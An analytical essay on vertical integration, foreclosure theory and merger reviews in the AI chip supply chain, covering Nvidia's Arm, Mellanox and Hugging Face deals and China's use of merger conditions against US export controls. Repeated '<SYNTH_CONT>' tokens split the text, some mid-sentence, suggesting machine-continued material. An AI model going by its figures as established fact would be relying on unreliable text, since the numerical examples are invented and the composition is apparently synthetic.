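Export controls also work by refusing supply. They need little enforcement if an integrated company would turn away the same buyers anyway, but officials have to monitor the company if it earns more by selling to those buyers.

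Economists call the supplier of an input "upstream" and the company that uses it "downstream". A chip designer is upstream of a cloud company, which is upstream of an AI developer.

### One chain, one monopoly profit

The Chicago School, a group of lawyers and economists that included Robert Bork and Richard Posner, thought a monopolist had nothing to gain from foreclosure, or cutting off rivals. In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) summarise the argument that a company controlling one essential step of production can already collect the whole monopoly profit there, so taking over the next step would not increase its profit.

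For example, suppose one designer makes the only usable chip, at a cost of 40 each. Cloud companies turn each chip into one unit of hosting at no extra cost, and customers buy 160 − P units at price P. If many cloud companies compete until they make no profit, the designer charges 100 per chip, sells 60 and makes a profit of (100 − 40) × 60 = 3,600.

Now the designer buys one of the cloud companies and cuts off the rest. It faces the same customers as before. At a price of 100 it still earns 3,600, and at 110 or 90 it earns 3,500. It may even earn less than before, because the companies it cut off may have served some customers better than its own cloud does.

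According to the economist Steven Salop, Bork also thought that foreclosure usually just changed who bought from whom. If one cloud company buys only from its own designer, the designers it used to buy from have more chips to sell to everyone else. Bork also argued that mergers between suppliers and customers lower prices by removing a second profit margin.

### Why a monopolist might refuse anyway

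*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) points out that the Chicago argument assumes the monopolist can limit its own sales, which it often can't.

Suppose there are only two cloud companies, and the designer offers each of them 30 chips for 3,000. If both accept, hosting sells for 100 and the designer makes a profit of 3,600. But once the first company has signed, the designer can privately offer the second one 45 chips. The price of hosting then falls to 85, so the second company can pay up to 3,825. After the cost of the extra chips, the designer makes 225 more, while the first company takes in only 2,550 from chips that cost it 3,000.

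The two cloud companies expect this, so neither will pay 3,000 for 30 chips. In Hart and Tirole's solution, each buys 40 chips, hosting sells for 80, and the designer earns 3,200, even though it has no competitor.

If the designer owns one of the cloud companies, every chip it sells to the other lowers its own hosting revenue. It therefore gives its own cloud 60 chips and refuses to sell to the other. This earns it 3,600, the monopoly profit it could not collect before it owned a cloud company.

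This result depends on what buyers believe about offers they can't see. Hart and Tirole assume that a buyer that gets a surprising offer doesn't change its guess about the other buyer's offer. If each buyer instead believed that both always get the same terms, the designer could hold its sales to 60 without a merger.

The problem gets worse with more buyers. By the same arithmetic, the designer earns 2,000 with five cloud companies and 1,100 with eleven, so with eleven it gains more from buying one and shutting out the others. This complicates efforts to increase competition in the stack, because adding cloud companies without adding chip designers gives a dominant designer a stronger reason to integrate.

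Rey and Tirole point out that equal-treatment rules can also backfire. If the designer has to offer both companies the same terms, it can charge 70 per chip plus a fixed fee of 900. Each company then buys 30 chips, the designer earns 3,600 and hosting costs 100 instead of 80, because the rule has made the designer's promise believable. Sitaraman and Narechania's proposal to make chip companies treat customers equally could raise prices in the same way, though it would keep the second cloud company in business.

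Hart and Tirole give several reasons why an exclusive contract often fails to do the same job as a merger. The favoured buyer can't easily monitor the seller's shipments, courts have been hostile to such contracts, and outsiders who buy the product legitimately can resell it to the excluded company.

### When chips are scarce

A designer with limited capacity cannot flood the market. Rey and Tirole note that a tight capacity limit, if buyers can see it, protects them from being undercut later. Accelerator buyers have had that protection because packaging and memory have been in short supply, so the commitment problem probably explains little of what cloud companies and chip designers have done in recent years.

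Hart and Tirole's "scarce supplies" case fits better. Here suppliers can't meet demand, and a buyer merges with one of them to secure its limited output for itself. The other buyer may go out of business. Any remaining supplier would then have only one customer and might stop investing. To prevent this, the second supplier and the second buyer may merge too, which Hart and Tirole call bandwagoning. Cloud companies' rush to design their own chips looks a little like bandwagoning, although they also want cheaper chips, and would even without a shortage.

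Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) showed in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* that an integrated firm can profit from refusing to supply a rival even when suppliers compete. Suppose two chip designers compete and sell chips at their cost of 40. One merges with a cloud company and stops supplying a rival cloud company. The other designer, now the rival's only source, raises its price to, say, 55. The merged company still gets chips for 40, so it can win customers or raise its own prices.

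The weak point is that the merged company could profit by selling chips to its competitor at 54. It has to forgo that profit, and Hart and Tirole criticise earlier models for assuming that it can.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this general strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. The integrated company profits as soon as a competitor has to charge more, even if that competitor stays in business.

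### The second profit margin

A merger can also lower prices. In the earlier example with a single designer, suppose one cloud company has all the hosting customers. The designer charges 100 per chip, and the cloud company adds its own margin, charges 130 and sells 30 units. The designer earns 1,800 and the cloud company 900. If they merge, they charge 100, sell 60 units and earn 3,600 together, a third more than before.

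In its guidelines on such mergers, the European Commission (2008) gave two reasons to discount this benefit. A supply contract with volume discounts may already have removed the double margin. And if capacity is limited and other buyers would pay as much for the chips, each chip the merged company uses itself is one it can't sell, so it has less reason to expand.

Both apply to accelerators. Large buyers negotiate long contracts, and a merger can't produce more chips while packaging lines are full. If the factories in the example could make only 30 chips, hosting would sell for 130 with or without the merger.

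*Vertical mergers without foreclosure* (Kadner-Graziano, 2024) describes another effect that pushes prices up. A merged company that still supplies its competitor earns money whenever the competitor makes a sale, so it competes less fiercely for the competitor's customers.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition agencies ask whether the merged company could foreclose its rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), a draft of new EU merger guidelines, gives a detailed method for answering each question. The Commission adopted the final version in December for mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

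To be able to cut off rivals, the company needs a practical way to refuse or degrade supply, and significant market power in at least one of the markets. Rivals may be able to get around this by redesigning their products or finding another supplier. In the draft, the Commission gives less weight to alternative suppliers that are concentrated in one region, because a trade disruption could remove them all together. Most alternatives to Nvidia have this problem, since TSMC makes them too.

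**Incentive.** Refusing a chip to a competing cloud company costs the merged company its margin on that chip. In return, some of the competitor's customers leave, and some of those come to the merged company. Refusal pays if:

d × r × M > m

Here m is the chip margin given up, d is the share of the competitor's customers who leave (the departure rate), and r is the share of leavers who come to the merged company (the diversion ratio). M is what the merged company earns on each customer it gains this way, including what it earns on the chip used to serve them.

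The figures in the next table are invented. The merged company earns 15,000 from hosting on each chip, on top of the chip margin. In the first row, the competitor can buy other chips to serve some of its customers, so only half leave. In the other rows, 90 per cent leave. In every row, 60 per cent of those who leave move to the merged company.

| Invented case | Chip margin given up | Share recaptured (d × r) | Gain per recaptured customer | Net result per refused chip |
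|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor has other chips | 10,000 | 30% | 25,000 | −2,500 |
| Competitor has few alternatives | 10,000 | 54% | 25,000 | +3,500 |
| Few alternatives, expensive chip | 30,000 | 54% | 45,000 | −5,700 |
| Few alternatives, expensive chip, sold out | 0 | 54% | 15,000 | +8,100 |

The third row shows that market power in chips doesn't by itself make refusal attractive. A designer with very high margins, such as Nvidia, gives up a lot of profit on each chip it refuses to sell. To break even, it would have to attract two-thirds of the competitor's customers, compared with 40 per cent for the cheaper chip.

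A shortage reverses the result. If the designer has sold out, it loses nothing by refusing a rival, because another buyer takes the chip at the same price. The designer still gains when the rival's customers move to its own hosting service, but it gains only the hosting margin, because the chips that serve them come from the same limited supply.

A designer with a 10 per cent stake in the cloud company, and no other claim on its profits, would collect only 810 of the 8,100. Minority stakes like those Nvidia has bought in its customers therefore give it much less reason to withhold chips from other customers than full ownership would.

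A company that would lose money by refusing to supply a rival can still use the threat of refusal to raise its price. In the first row, the designer would have lost 10,000 per chip before the merger if talks with the competing cloud company broke down. After the merger it would lose only 2,500, because it would win back 7,500 from customers who moved. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the chip's price rises by half of the 7,500, or 3,750. The Commission treats this kind of pressure as partial foreclosure.

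The Commission would also look for gains that come later. An integrated company might lose money for a year or two by refusing to supply a new competitor, to keep it too small to survive. These cases are harder to quantify, and the Commission would rely partly on internal documents and past conduct. It would give little weight to a company's contractual promises or its concern for its reputation.

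**Effect.** Refusing to supply rivals, even profitably, may not harm competition if enough strong competitors remain. The Commission would consider how many rivals the merged company could foreclose and how important they are. An input can matter even if it is a small part of rivals' costs.

### What happens without a merger

A company that becomes integrated without buying another company never faces a merger review. In the United States, a rival would have to sue under monopoly law, which generally lets companies choose their customers. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson describes the test a federal court used in a case against Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. It must also have given up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude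 the rival.

Slawson applies the test to a hypothetical in which Microsoft dominates cloud computing. If Microsoft cut off every AI developer except OpenAI while it had spare computing power it could have sold, it would probably lose the case. If it moved that computing power to its own AI work and its models improved substantially, it would win. Most real disputes would fall between the two, and Slawson expects them to be very hard to win.

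A chip shortage thus removes a company's cost of refusing to supply rivals, as in the last row of the table, and gives it a respectable explanation, since it can always say that it needs the chips itself. The OECD reports that competition authorities have taken little enforcement action in AI computing so far.

### Evidence from other industries

Theory shows that foreclosure can happen but is much less informative about how often it does. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) criticizes the newer models for this and argues that they let lawyers pick whichever one suits their case.

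Rey and Tirole describe a laboratory test by Stephen Martin and colleagues, with one player as the supplier and two as its customers. When the supplier made its offers in public, or had merged with a customer, output and profit came close to the monopoly level. When an unmerged supplier made its offers in secret, output was often higher and profit lower. This is good evidence that the commitment problem is real, although the players' beliefs about each other's offers varied widely.

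Studies of actual industries gave mixed results. Tasneem Chipty found that American cable operators that owned television channels tended to exclude competing ones. Christopher Snyder found that shares in Guinness, which wasn't integrated, rose when British officials moved against brewers' ownership of pubs, suggesting that investors thought the practice had been hurting Guinness. Joseph and Wallace Mullin, however, concluded that US Steel's lease of a huge body of iron ore in the 1900s benefited the railways, the largest users of steel. Michael Riordan questioned this, because existing railways might have welcomed expensive steel if it stopped anyone from building new lines.

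Hart and Tirole applied their theory to cement, among other industries. *Cementing Relationships* (2007), by Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson, tested it using several decades of US census data on cement and concrete plants. In local markets that became more integrated, prices fell, output rose, and new companies kept entering at the same rate. The integrated companies were more productive, apparently because they ran many concrete plants close together and could coordinate deliveries. Companies that ran equally large local concrete businesses without owning any cement plants did just as well, so the advantage did not come from the merger itself.

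Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed the wider literature the same year in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*. They concluded that in most circumstances, integration that profits companies also benefits consumers, and said the weight of the evidence had surprised them.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee and colleagues (2018) found that integration in American regional sports channels reduced double margins but also gave owners a reason to withhold channels from competing distributors. Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall (2020) found that after Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought their bottlers, Coke and Pepsi products became cheaper, while Dr Pepper drinks from the same bottlers became more expensive. Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton reviewed the literature in 2021 and found the evidence too mixed to support a general presumption that vertical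 mergers are harmless.

I would not rely heavily on these studies for AI chips. Regulators had allowed most of the mergers they cover, so the worst proposals may be missing from the data. Cement also has many producers, while the important layers of the chip stack have one to three. Hart and Tirole advised looking hardest at mergers involving large or low-cost companies that had been supplying the merging parties' rivals, and a merger involving a leading accelerator designer would usually fit that description.

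### When a government orders the refusal

None of these economists set out to explain export controls, so the comparison that follows is the author's own analysis, with invented figures.

A company refuses customers whose business it can win for itself, while a government refuses customers because of where they are or what they might do, so the two would refuse few of the same customers. An American company that designs chips and runs a cloud would gain most by cutting off another American cloud company, because the two compete for the same customers. It would gain almost nothing by cutting off Alibaba's business inside China if it couldn't serve Alibaba's customers there. In the formula, r is close to zero, so the company would rather sell.

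Integration therefore does little to bring about the refusal to sell that a government wants. Hart and Tirole's model suggests that a profit-seeking supplier would keep selling to a buyer that can turn to a less efficient source. It would offer about as much as that source would, at a slightly lower price. This resembles the Brookings advice to sell China enough good chips to weaken Huawei, and Nvidia has asked to do this.

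The result is different when refused buyers can rent chips. Suppose a government bans chip sales to a country. Half of the refused buyers rent the same designer's chips from foreign cloud companies, a tenth rent from a cloud company that keeps its custom chips in-house, and the rest go without. A chip again earns its designer 30,000, and hosting earns another 15,000.

| Company | Ban on sales | Ban on sales and rental |
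|---|---|---|
| Designer without a cloud, chips to spare | −15,000 | −30,000 |
| Designer without a cloud, sold out | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company that keeps its own chips, capacity to spare | +4,500 | 0 |

*Invented figures: gain or loss per refused chip, compared with no ban.*

The cloud company gains from a ban on chip sales abroad because it sells no chips there and can rent computing power to some of the refused buyers. Its interest therefore matches the government's. A rental ban takes those customers away, so the company that supported the sales ban has a reason to oppose the rental ban. The chip designer dislikes both bans, and wants the rental market to stay open because its chips fill the foreign data centres. If the cloud company starts selling its chips, as Google has, it also bears some of the designer's losses.

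How much a chip designer loses by refusing a buyer depends more on whether chips are scarce than on how the industry is structured. A designer that is sold out loses only the premium the refused buyer would have paid. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 is an exception, because the company had made those chips for one market and couldn't easily sell them in another. On this reasoning, chip companies should complain least about export controls while demand exceeds supply and most when there is a glut, so a government that finds compliance easy in 2026 shouldn't assume this will last.

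But Nvidia lobbied against the controls during a shortage, so lost margin can't be its only concern. The Commission's idea of gains that come later offers an explanation. Foreclosure usually deprives rivals of customers by refusing to deal, but Nvidia's sales to China deprive Huawei of the customers it needs to improve its chips and software. A ban gives Huawei those customers, so Nvidia's private interest conflicts with the government's even when Nvidia would have sold the chips elsewhere at the same price.

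A limit on quantity is easier for a seller to accept than a ban, and it might even raise profits. In the earlier example with two cloud companies, the designer earned 3,200 because it couldn't commit to selling fewer chips. An official cap of 60 chips would solve that problem and raise its profit to 3,600. Washington's limit on H200 sales to China could in principle raise Nvidia's prices there in the same way, but Beijing has kept purchases too far below the limit for that to happen.

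Integration may help a government more by keeping chips in the firm's possession than by changing the firm's incentives. Hart and Tirole warn that outsiders may resell a product to an excluded buyer, much like chip smugglers do. A designer that sells its chips has to trust every later owner, while a cloud company that keeps them in its own buildings doesn't have to prevent resale, though it still has to know who is renting them.

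## What merger decisions did to the chip stack

Competition agencies have to judge a merger before the merged company can cut anyone off, so they rely mostly on prediction and bargaining. In six large deals since 2016 involving companies in or near the AI chip stack, no court issued a ruling. The US president blocked one deal, the companies abandoned three before regulators had finished their reviews, and two went ahead on conditions.

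| Deal | Price | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom–Qualcomm | $117 billion | US: less research, weaker American position in 5G | President blocked it, March 2018 |
| Qualcomm–NXP | $44 billion | China: no decision published | Abandoned, July 2018 |
| Nvidia–Mellanox | $6.9 billion | China: bundling and refusal to supply | Completed on seven conditions, April 2020 |
| Nvidia–Arm | $40 billion | US, UK, EU: foreclosure of Arm's licensees | Abandoned, February 2022 |
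| Intel–Tower | $5.4 billion | China: no decision published | Abandoned, August 2023 |
| Synopsys–Ansys | $35 billion | US, EU, UK, China: overlapping products | Completed after sales of some products, July 2025 |

In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) profiled 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and examined all 300 possible pairs of them. He found about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth over $100 million and at least 40 antitrust cases, but picked out only two antitrust actions as especially noteworthy. One concerned the Nvidia–Arm deal, and the other concerned a merger of two makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which the companies dropped in 2015 after the US Justice Department objected.

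Aguirre also found that companies in the chain became dominant mainly by growing, and much less by buying competitors. If he is right, merger control could not have prevented most of the concentration in the stack, and TSMC and ASML would be dominant whatever the agencies had done. The agencies' decisions had more effect on who owns neighbouring layers.

### Broadcom and Qualcomm

In November 2017, Broadcom, then legally based in Singapore, made a hostile bid for Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, intervened before Qualcomm's shareholders could vote on Broadcom's candidates for the board.

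The Treasury, which chairs the committee, wrote on 5 March 2018 that it expected Broadcom to cut Qualcomm's long-term research, partly because Broadcom had lined up $106 billion of debt for the purchase. It feared that Qualcomm would then lose influence over the technical standards for 5G mobile networks and that Huawei would probably gain it. President Trump prohibited the takeover a week later. US law does not let courts review a president's findings in such cases, so Broadcom had little choice but to withdraw.

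The committee feared that the merged company would invent less, and it wanted a strong American company helping to set wireless standards. It was not worried about foreclosure. Competition and security concerns both seem to have weighed against the merger, although Aguirre cites the case as one where market power and security interests conflicted. Both companies sold wireless chips, so a competition agency would have had its own reasons to object.

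Broadcom moved its legal home to the United States soon afterwards. It was already turning Google's TPU designs into chips, and it still does. Nobody can know whether that business would have grown as much if Broadcom had acquired Qualcomm.

### Two deals that ran out of time in China

Qualcomm was itself trying to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and contactless payments. The European Commission approved the purchase in January 2018 after Qualcomm promised, among other things, to keep licensing NXP's contactless technology to others. China had not ruled by the contract's deadline in July 2018, and Qualcomm dropped the deal and paid NXP a $2 billion fee, Competition Policy International reports.

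The review had taken place during a trade war. That December, after a dinner between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said Xi was open to approving the purchase if Qualcomm proposed it again. Qualcomm replied that it was too late. A regulator with a serious competition objection would have been unlikely to drop it after a meeting between the two leaders, so the offer is good evidence that the delay was at least partly political.

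Intel similarly failed to buy Tower, an Israeli foundry that makes specialised chips on older processes. Intel wanted Tower's experience of manufacturing for outside customers, which TSMC has and Intel lacked. It announced the purchase in February 2022, waited eighteen months for Chinese approval, then gave up and paid Tower $353 million. China's regulator published no objection, so any theory of harm it had remains unknown. Tower doesn't make AI accelerators, so the failed deal probably had little effect on their supply, though it made Intel's attempt to become a foundry somewhat harder.

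In both cases China stopped the deal by not ruling on it. A company can challenge a refusal or negotiate over an objection, but it can do little when a regulator doesn't answer and its financing and contract have expiry dates.

### Nvidia and Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs are used in nearly all phones, from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Arm made no chips itself and had always licensed its designs to companies that compete with one another.

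The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It made the standard foreclosure argument that Nvidia could withhold or delay new Arm designs, or charge more for them, to hurt Arm licensees that competed with it. These companies competed with Nvidia in chips for driver assistance, networking processors for data centres and Arm-based processors for cloud companies. The FTC also alleged that Nvidia would see confidential plans that licensees share with Arm, and would drop Arm projects that threatened its own products.

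It seems Nvidia would have had a strong incentive to turn Arm licensees away, because it would have lost only a small royalty on each chip, while it earns thousands of dollars on an accelerator.

British officials reached a similar view and rejected Nvidia's offer to make commitments about its conduct. They also opened a national security review. The European Commission was still investigating when Nvidia and SoftBank ended the deal in February 2022, six months before the FTC's trial was due to start. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

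Aguirre calls this the first big vertical merger in the AI supply chain to end after litigation. The case set no legal precedent because no judge ruled on the merits of the FTC's claims.

### What China demanded for Mellanox

Mellanox, an Israeli company, made network equipment that lets thousands of processors work on one task. Nvidia agreed to buy it in March 2019. US authorities cleared the deal without conditions, as Bera reported, and the EU and Mexico approved it that December. The deal still needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which could review it because Mellanox sold so much in China. Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026) puts Mellanox's Chinese revenue in 2019 at $372 million, well over a quarter of its total.

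The best contemporary account of the decision is by a law firm, in Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). SAMR found these market shares:

| Product | Company | World | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR relied on what lawyers call a conglomerate theory, since the two companies didn't compete and neither supplied the other with an essential input. Data centres buy accelerators and network equipment together, so a company that dominates both can make customers who need one buy the other. A rival that sells only network equipment then loses customers even if its product is better. SAMR also feared that the merged company would refuse supply, make its products work badly with competitors' equipment, or exploit what it learned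 about competitors' plans, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026).

After almost a year, SAMR approved the purchase on 16 April 2020 with seven conditions. It published five:

- Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy accelerators and network equipment together, or treat customers who buy only one of them worse.
- It must keep supplying both to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and let customers buy and stockpile them for up to a year.
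- Its accelerators must keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' accelerators.
- Mellanox's communication software must remain open source.
- Nvidia must protect confidential information from other manufacturers, and keep its accelerator and network teams apart.

Terms of this kind are common in China. Clifford Chance (2022), another law firm, found fair-supply obligations in seven of the ten conditional approvals that SAMR had published since 2020. But the stockpiling right was new, and Akin Gump thought SAMR wanted it in case Washington tightened export controls. The firm gave partly the same explanation for the open-source condition. It wrote this in May 2020, more than two years before the US barred Nvidia's best accelerators from China.

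Nvidia also had to wait six years before it could ask SAMR to lift the conditions, compared with two to five years in nearly all of SAMR's recent cases. The conditions still apply, and will until SAMR agrees to remove them.

### Two governments, two incompatible orders

In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. Nvidia made weaker versions for Chinese customers, but new rules covered those too a year later, according to Fortune. Nvidia had promised SAMR that it would keep supplying its accelerators in China, but it could no longer lawfully sell the best of them there. A one-year stockpile could soften a sudden ban, but it would run out under a permanent one.

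China's market regulator, SAMR, opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington announced another round of chip controls. *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (Lim, 2024) described the investigation as part of China's preparations for Trump's return to office. Caixin Global (2024) reported that Nvidia could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its revenue.

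On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law and the 2020 conditions, and said it would investigate further. The notice, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025), does not identify the specific conditions or conduct at issue. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia has said in its filings that the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls.

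The announcement came on the second day of US–Chinese trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). After the two presidents reached a truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. But by 3 December 2026, according to Stan, SAMR had still not published a final conclusion in the Nvidia case. It had also not lifted the conditions, although Nvidia had been free to request this since April.

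Leaving the case open may well suit SAMR. To close it, SAMR would have to decide whether a company breaks a commitment to China when its own government forbids it to keep that commitment. Ruling against Nvidia would make American chip companies more reluctant to make such commitments, while clearing it would mean that Washington can override SAMR's supply conditions. Meanwhile, China's own officials have been rationing purchases of Nvidia's H200, which makes it harder to believe that SAMR's main concern is Chinese customers' access to Nvidia chips.

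### The secret condition

SAMR redacted two of the seven conditions, which Akin Gump said neither SAMR nor its predecessor had done before. The firm guessed that the redacted conditions concerned military customers, or perhaps the separation of the companies' research. One of the two seems to have become public in December 2026.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to the leaders of two congressional committees on 2 December that Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States after the Chinese regulator threatened to block the purchase. The leaders published the testimony five days later, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026). An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), describes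 this concession as redacted in documents, which fits one of the two secret conditions. Teter said the Chinese didn't want Nvidia to "all of a sudden turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get.

The promise makes sense only as a defence against US export controls. American export rules cover everything located in the United States and technology that originates there. They cover technology that an Israeli team develops in Israel only if some other rule applies, such as the foreign direct product rule. By keeping Mellanox's technology in Israel, SAMR removed the simplest legal way for Washington to restrict it, though other ways remained.

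This is probably the clearest case of a competition agency using a merger to weaken another country's export controls, and it worked for more than six years without the public knowing. It may have mattered because fast networks partly make up for weak chips. Globes describes a CBS News investigation of a company, majority-owned by a Chinese government fund, that connected about 1,000 Nvidia H800 accelerators with a Mellanox network in May 2024. The US had already banned H800 sales to China by then, though the documents don't show when the company's chips were sold.

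### The same conflict in design software

Synopsys, one of the three big suppliers of chip design software, announced in January 2024 that it would buy Ansys, whose software simulates how products behave physically. Western agencies treated the deal mainly as a horizontal merger because both companies sold tools for designing optical and photonic devices and for estimating a chip's power consumption. The FTC's settlement of May 2025 required Synopsys to sell its optical and photonic tools and Ansys to sell its power-analysis tool. The measurement company Keysight bought them.

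SAMR took longer to approve the merger. On 29 May, the day after the FTC announced its settlement, the US Commerce Department sent Synopsys a letter ordering it to stop selling design software to China without a licence. The department withdrew the order on 2 July, and SAMR approved the merger twelve days later. SAMR's conditions went beyond selling off tools and included honouring existing contracts with Chinese customers. Synopsys therefore promised to keep supplying those customers, which the US government had recently shown it could prevent.

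The Mellanox dispute could easily recur with Synopsys. If the US restricts design software again, Synopsys will have to choose, as Nvidia did, between obeying the US restrictions and keeping its merger commitments to SAMR, knowing that SAMR has accused Nvidia of a breach for obeying.

### Buying less than a company

Companies can get much of the benefit of a merger without merging. The OECD warned in 2025 that strategic partnerships and "acqui-hires", in which a company recruits a start-up's key staff and leaves the rest behind, can extend market power while staying below the thresholds for merger review. Nvidia has since made several such deals.

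In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running trained AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times what Nvidia had paid for Mellanox. Groq still exists as a company, but the deal removed much of its ability to compete as an independent rival. There was no conventional takeover for an agency to block, and under US merger rules a non-exclusive patent licence generally doesn't count as buying an asset, though an exclusive one can.

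**Intel.** Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of Intel shares went through review because US law requires notice of large share purchases, even when the buyer gets only a small minority stake. The FTC let it proceed in December 2025, and Nvidia completed it that month. Intel competes slightly with Nvidia in accelerators and supplies many of the central processors used alongside Nvidia's GPUs. The US government is also one of Intel's largest shareholders, so it was reviewing an investment in a company it partly owned.

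In March 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell, which helps Amazon and Microsoft design their custom chips. Marvell (2026) said it would supply custom accelerators that work with NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting chips. Nvidia thus has a financial interest in one of the two companies that cloud providers mostly rely on to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. The stake gives Nvidia no control of Marvell and little reason to sabotage other companies, but the technical partnership may lead more of the cloud providers' custom chips to use NVLink.

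Small purchases can also go unreviewed. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use their GPUs more efficiently, fell below the EU's thresholds. The European Commission examined it only because Italy asked, and cleared it in December 2024.

### The Justice Department's investigation

Nvidia also still buys whole companies, and on 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models. 方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the price is $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to keep staff, and that the site hosts more than three million models and has over 18 million users.

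The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia could harm AMD or Google without refusing anyone access, by making models easier to run on its own chips than on theirs, and developers might barely notice. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and continue to support other companies' chips and clouds.

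鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, relays a Reuters report that US officials questioning Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face have also examined the Groq licence, Run:ai and the 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which maintains widely used open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. They want to know whether Nvidia offers larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who also buy its network equipment and Groq processors. The investigation began under President Biden, and Reuters found no sign that Trump was personally involved. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

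The question about network equipment closely resembles the concern that China's regulator, SAMR, had in 2020. US authorities cleared the Mellanox purchase without conditions, while SAMR banned bundling, but only for customers in China. If the Justice Department does find bundling, SAMR will have predicted the problem better than the US authorities did, whatever its other motives.

By 29 October 2026 the department had not announced a challenge to the Hugging Face purchase or a "second request", the formal demand for documents that extends a merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

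### Did blocking Nvidia keep Arm neutral?

Arm's licensees still deal with a company that Nvidia doesn't own. Nvidia did not need to own Arm to build its data-centre processors, because it uses Arm's designs in them under licence.

But Arm has become less neutral anyway. SoftBank sold about a tenth of it on the stock market in 2023 and kept the rest. In 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which designs Arm-based server processors, and Arm said it was investing more in products beyond licensed designs, possibly including complete chips. Arm's owner therefore competes with some of Arm's customers. The FTC had objected to Nvidia's bid for Arm on the same grounds, though Ampere is far smaller than Nvidia. Arm also sued Qualcomm, one of its biggest licensees, over designs that Qualcomm had acquired with a start-up, and largely lost. Disputes like this give licensees a reason to consider the open RISC-V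 instruction set, which has no owner who could bring such a suit.

The main effect of Nvidia's failed bid for Arm on export controls was that Arm stayed in Britain. American rules already cover some of Arm's technology, but the British government licenses its exports from Britain and would have had less influence over an American subsidiary. American ownership would have given Washington more leverage through Arm, and China had good reason to oppose that, as its demands over the Mellanox deal show. China had not approved the Arm deal when Nvidia abandoned it.

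### Can Beijing stop American companies from merging?

China can stop some deals, at least when the target does a lot of business there. Two of the purchases in the table collapsed while waiting for approval from SAMR, and in both an American company was buying a foreign one. SAMR approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, another American company, with conditions. Two failures are too few to show that Beijing treats American targets more leniently, but companies must have learned from them to expect a long wait and to write large break-up fees into their contracts.

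China's power over American mergers depends on the companies' sales there. Since 2024, companies have normally had to notify SAMR only if at least two of them each have Chinese sales above 800 million yuan, roughly $110 million. Export controls reduce those sales, so over time fewer American mergers need China's approval. Hugging Face probably earns too little in China to meet that threshold, and licences like Groq's or small stakes like the one in Intel may not count as mergers there.

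SAMR can still review a deal that falls below the threshold. In October 2025 it began investigating Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, a small Israeli chip designer, which Qualcomm had completed without the regulator's approval. Any American company with customers, factories or suppliers in China has to take that risk seriously.

### What the agencies left out

In their published reasons for these six deals, the agencies wrote about research budgets, 5G standards, national security, foreclosure, bundling and overlapping products. None gave the governance of computing power as a ground, and none asked whether a merger would make accelerators easier to count or the merged company better able to limit what its chips could do. SAMR came closest, with terms that seem to have been meant to weaken the effect of export controls, but it kept the most revealing one secret.

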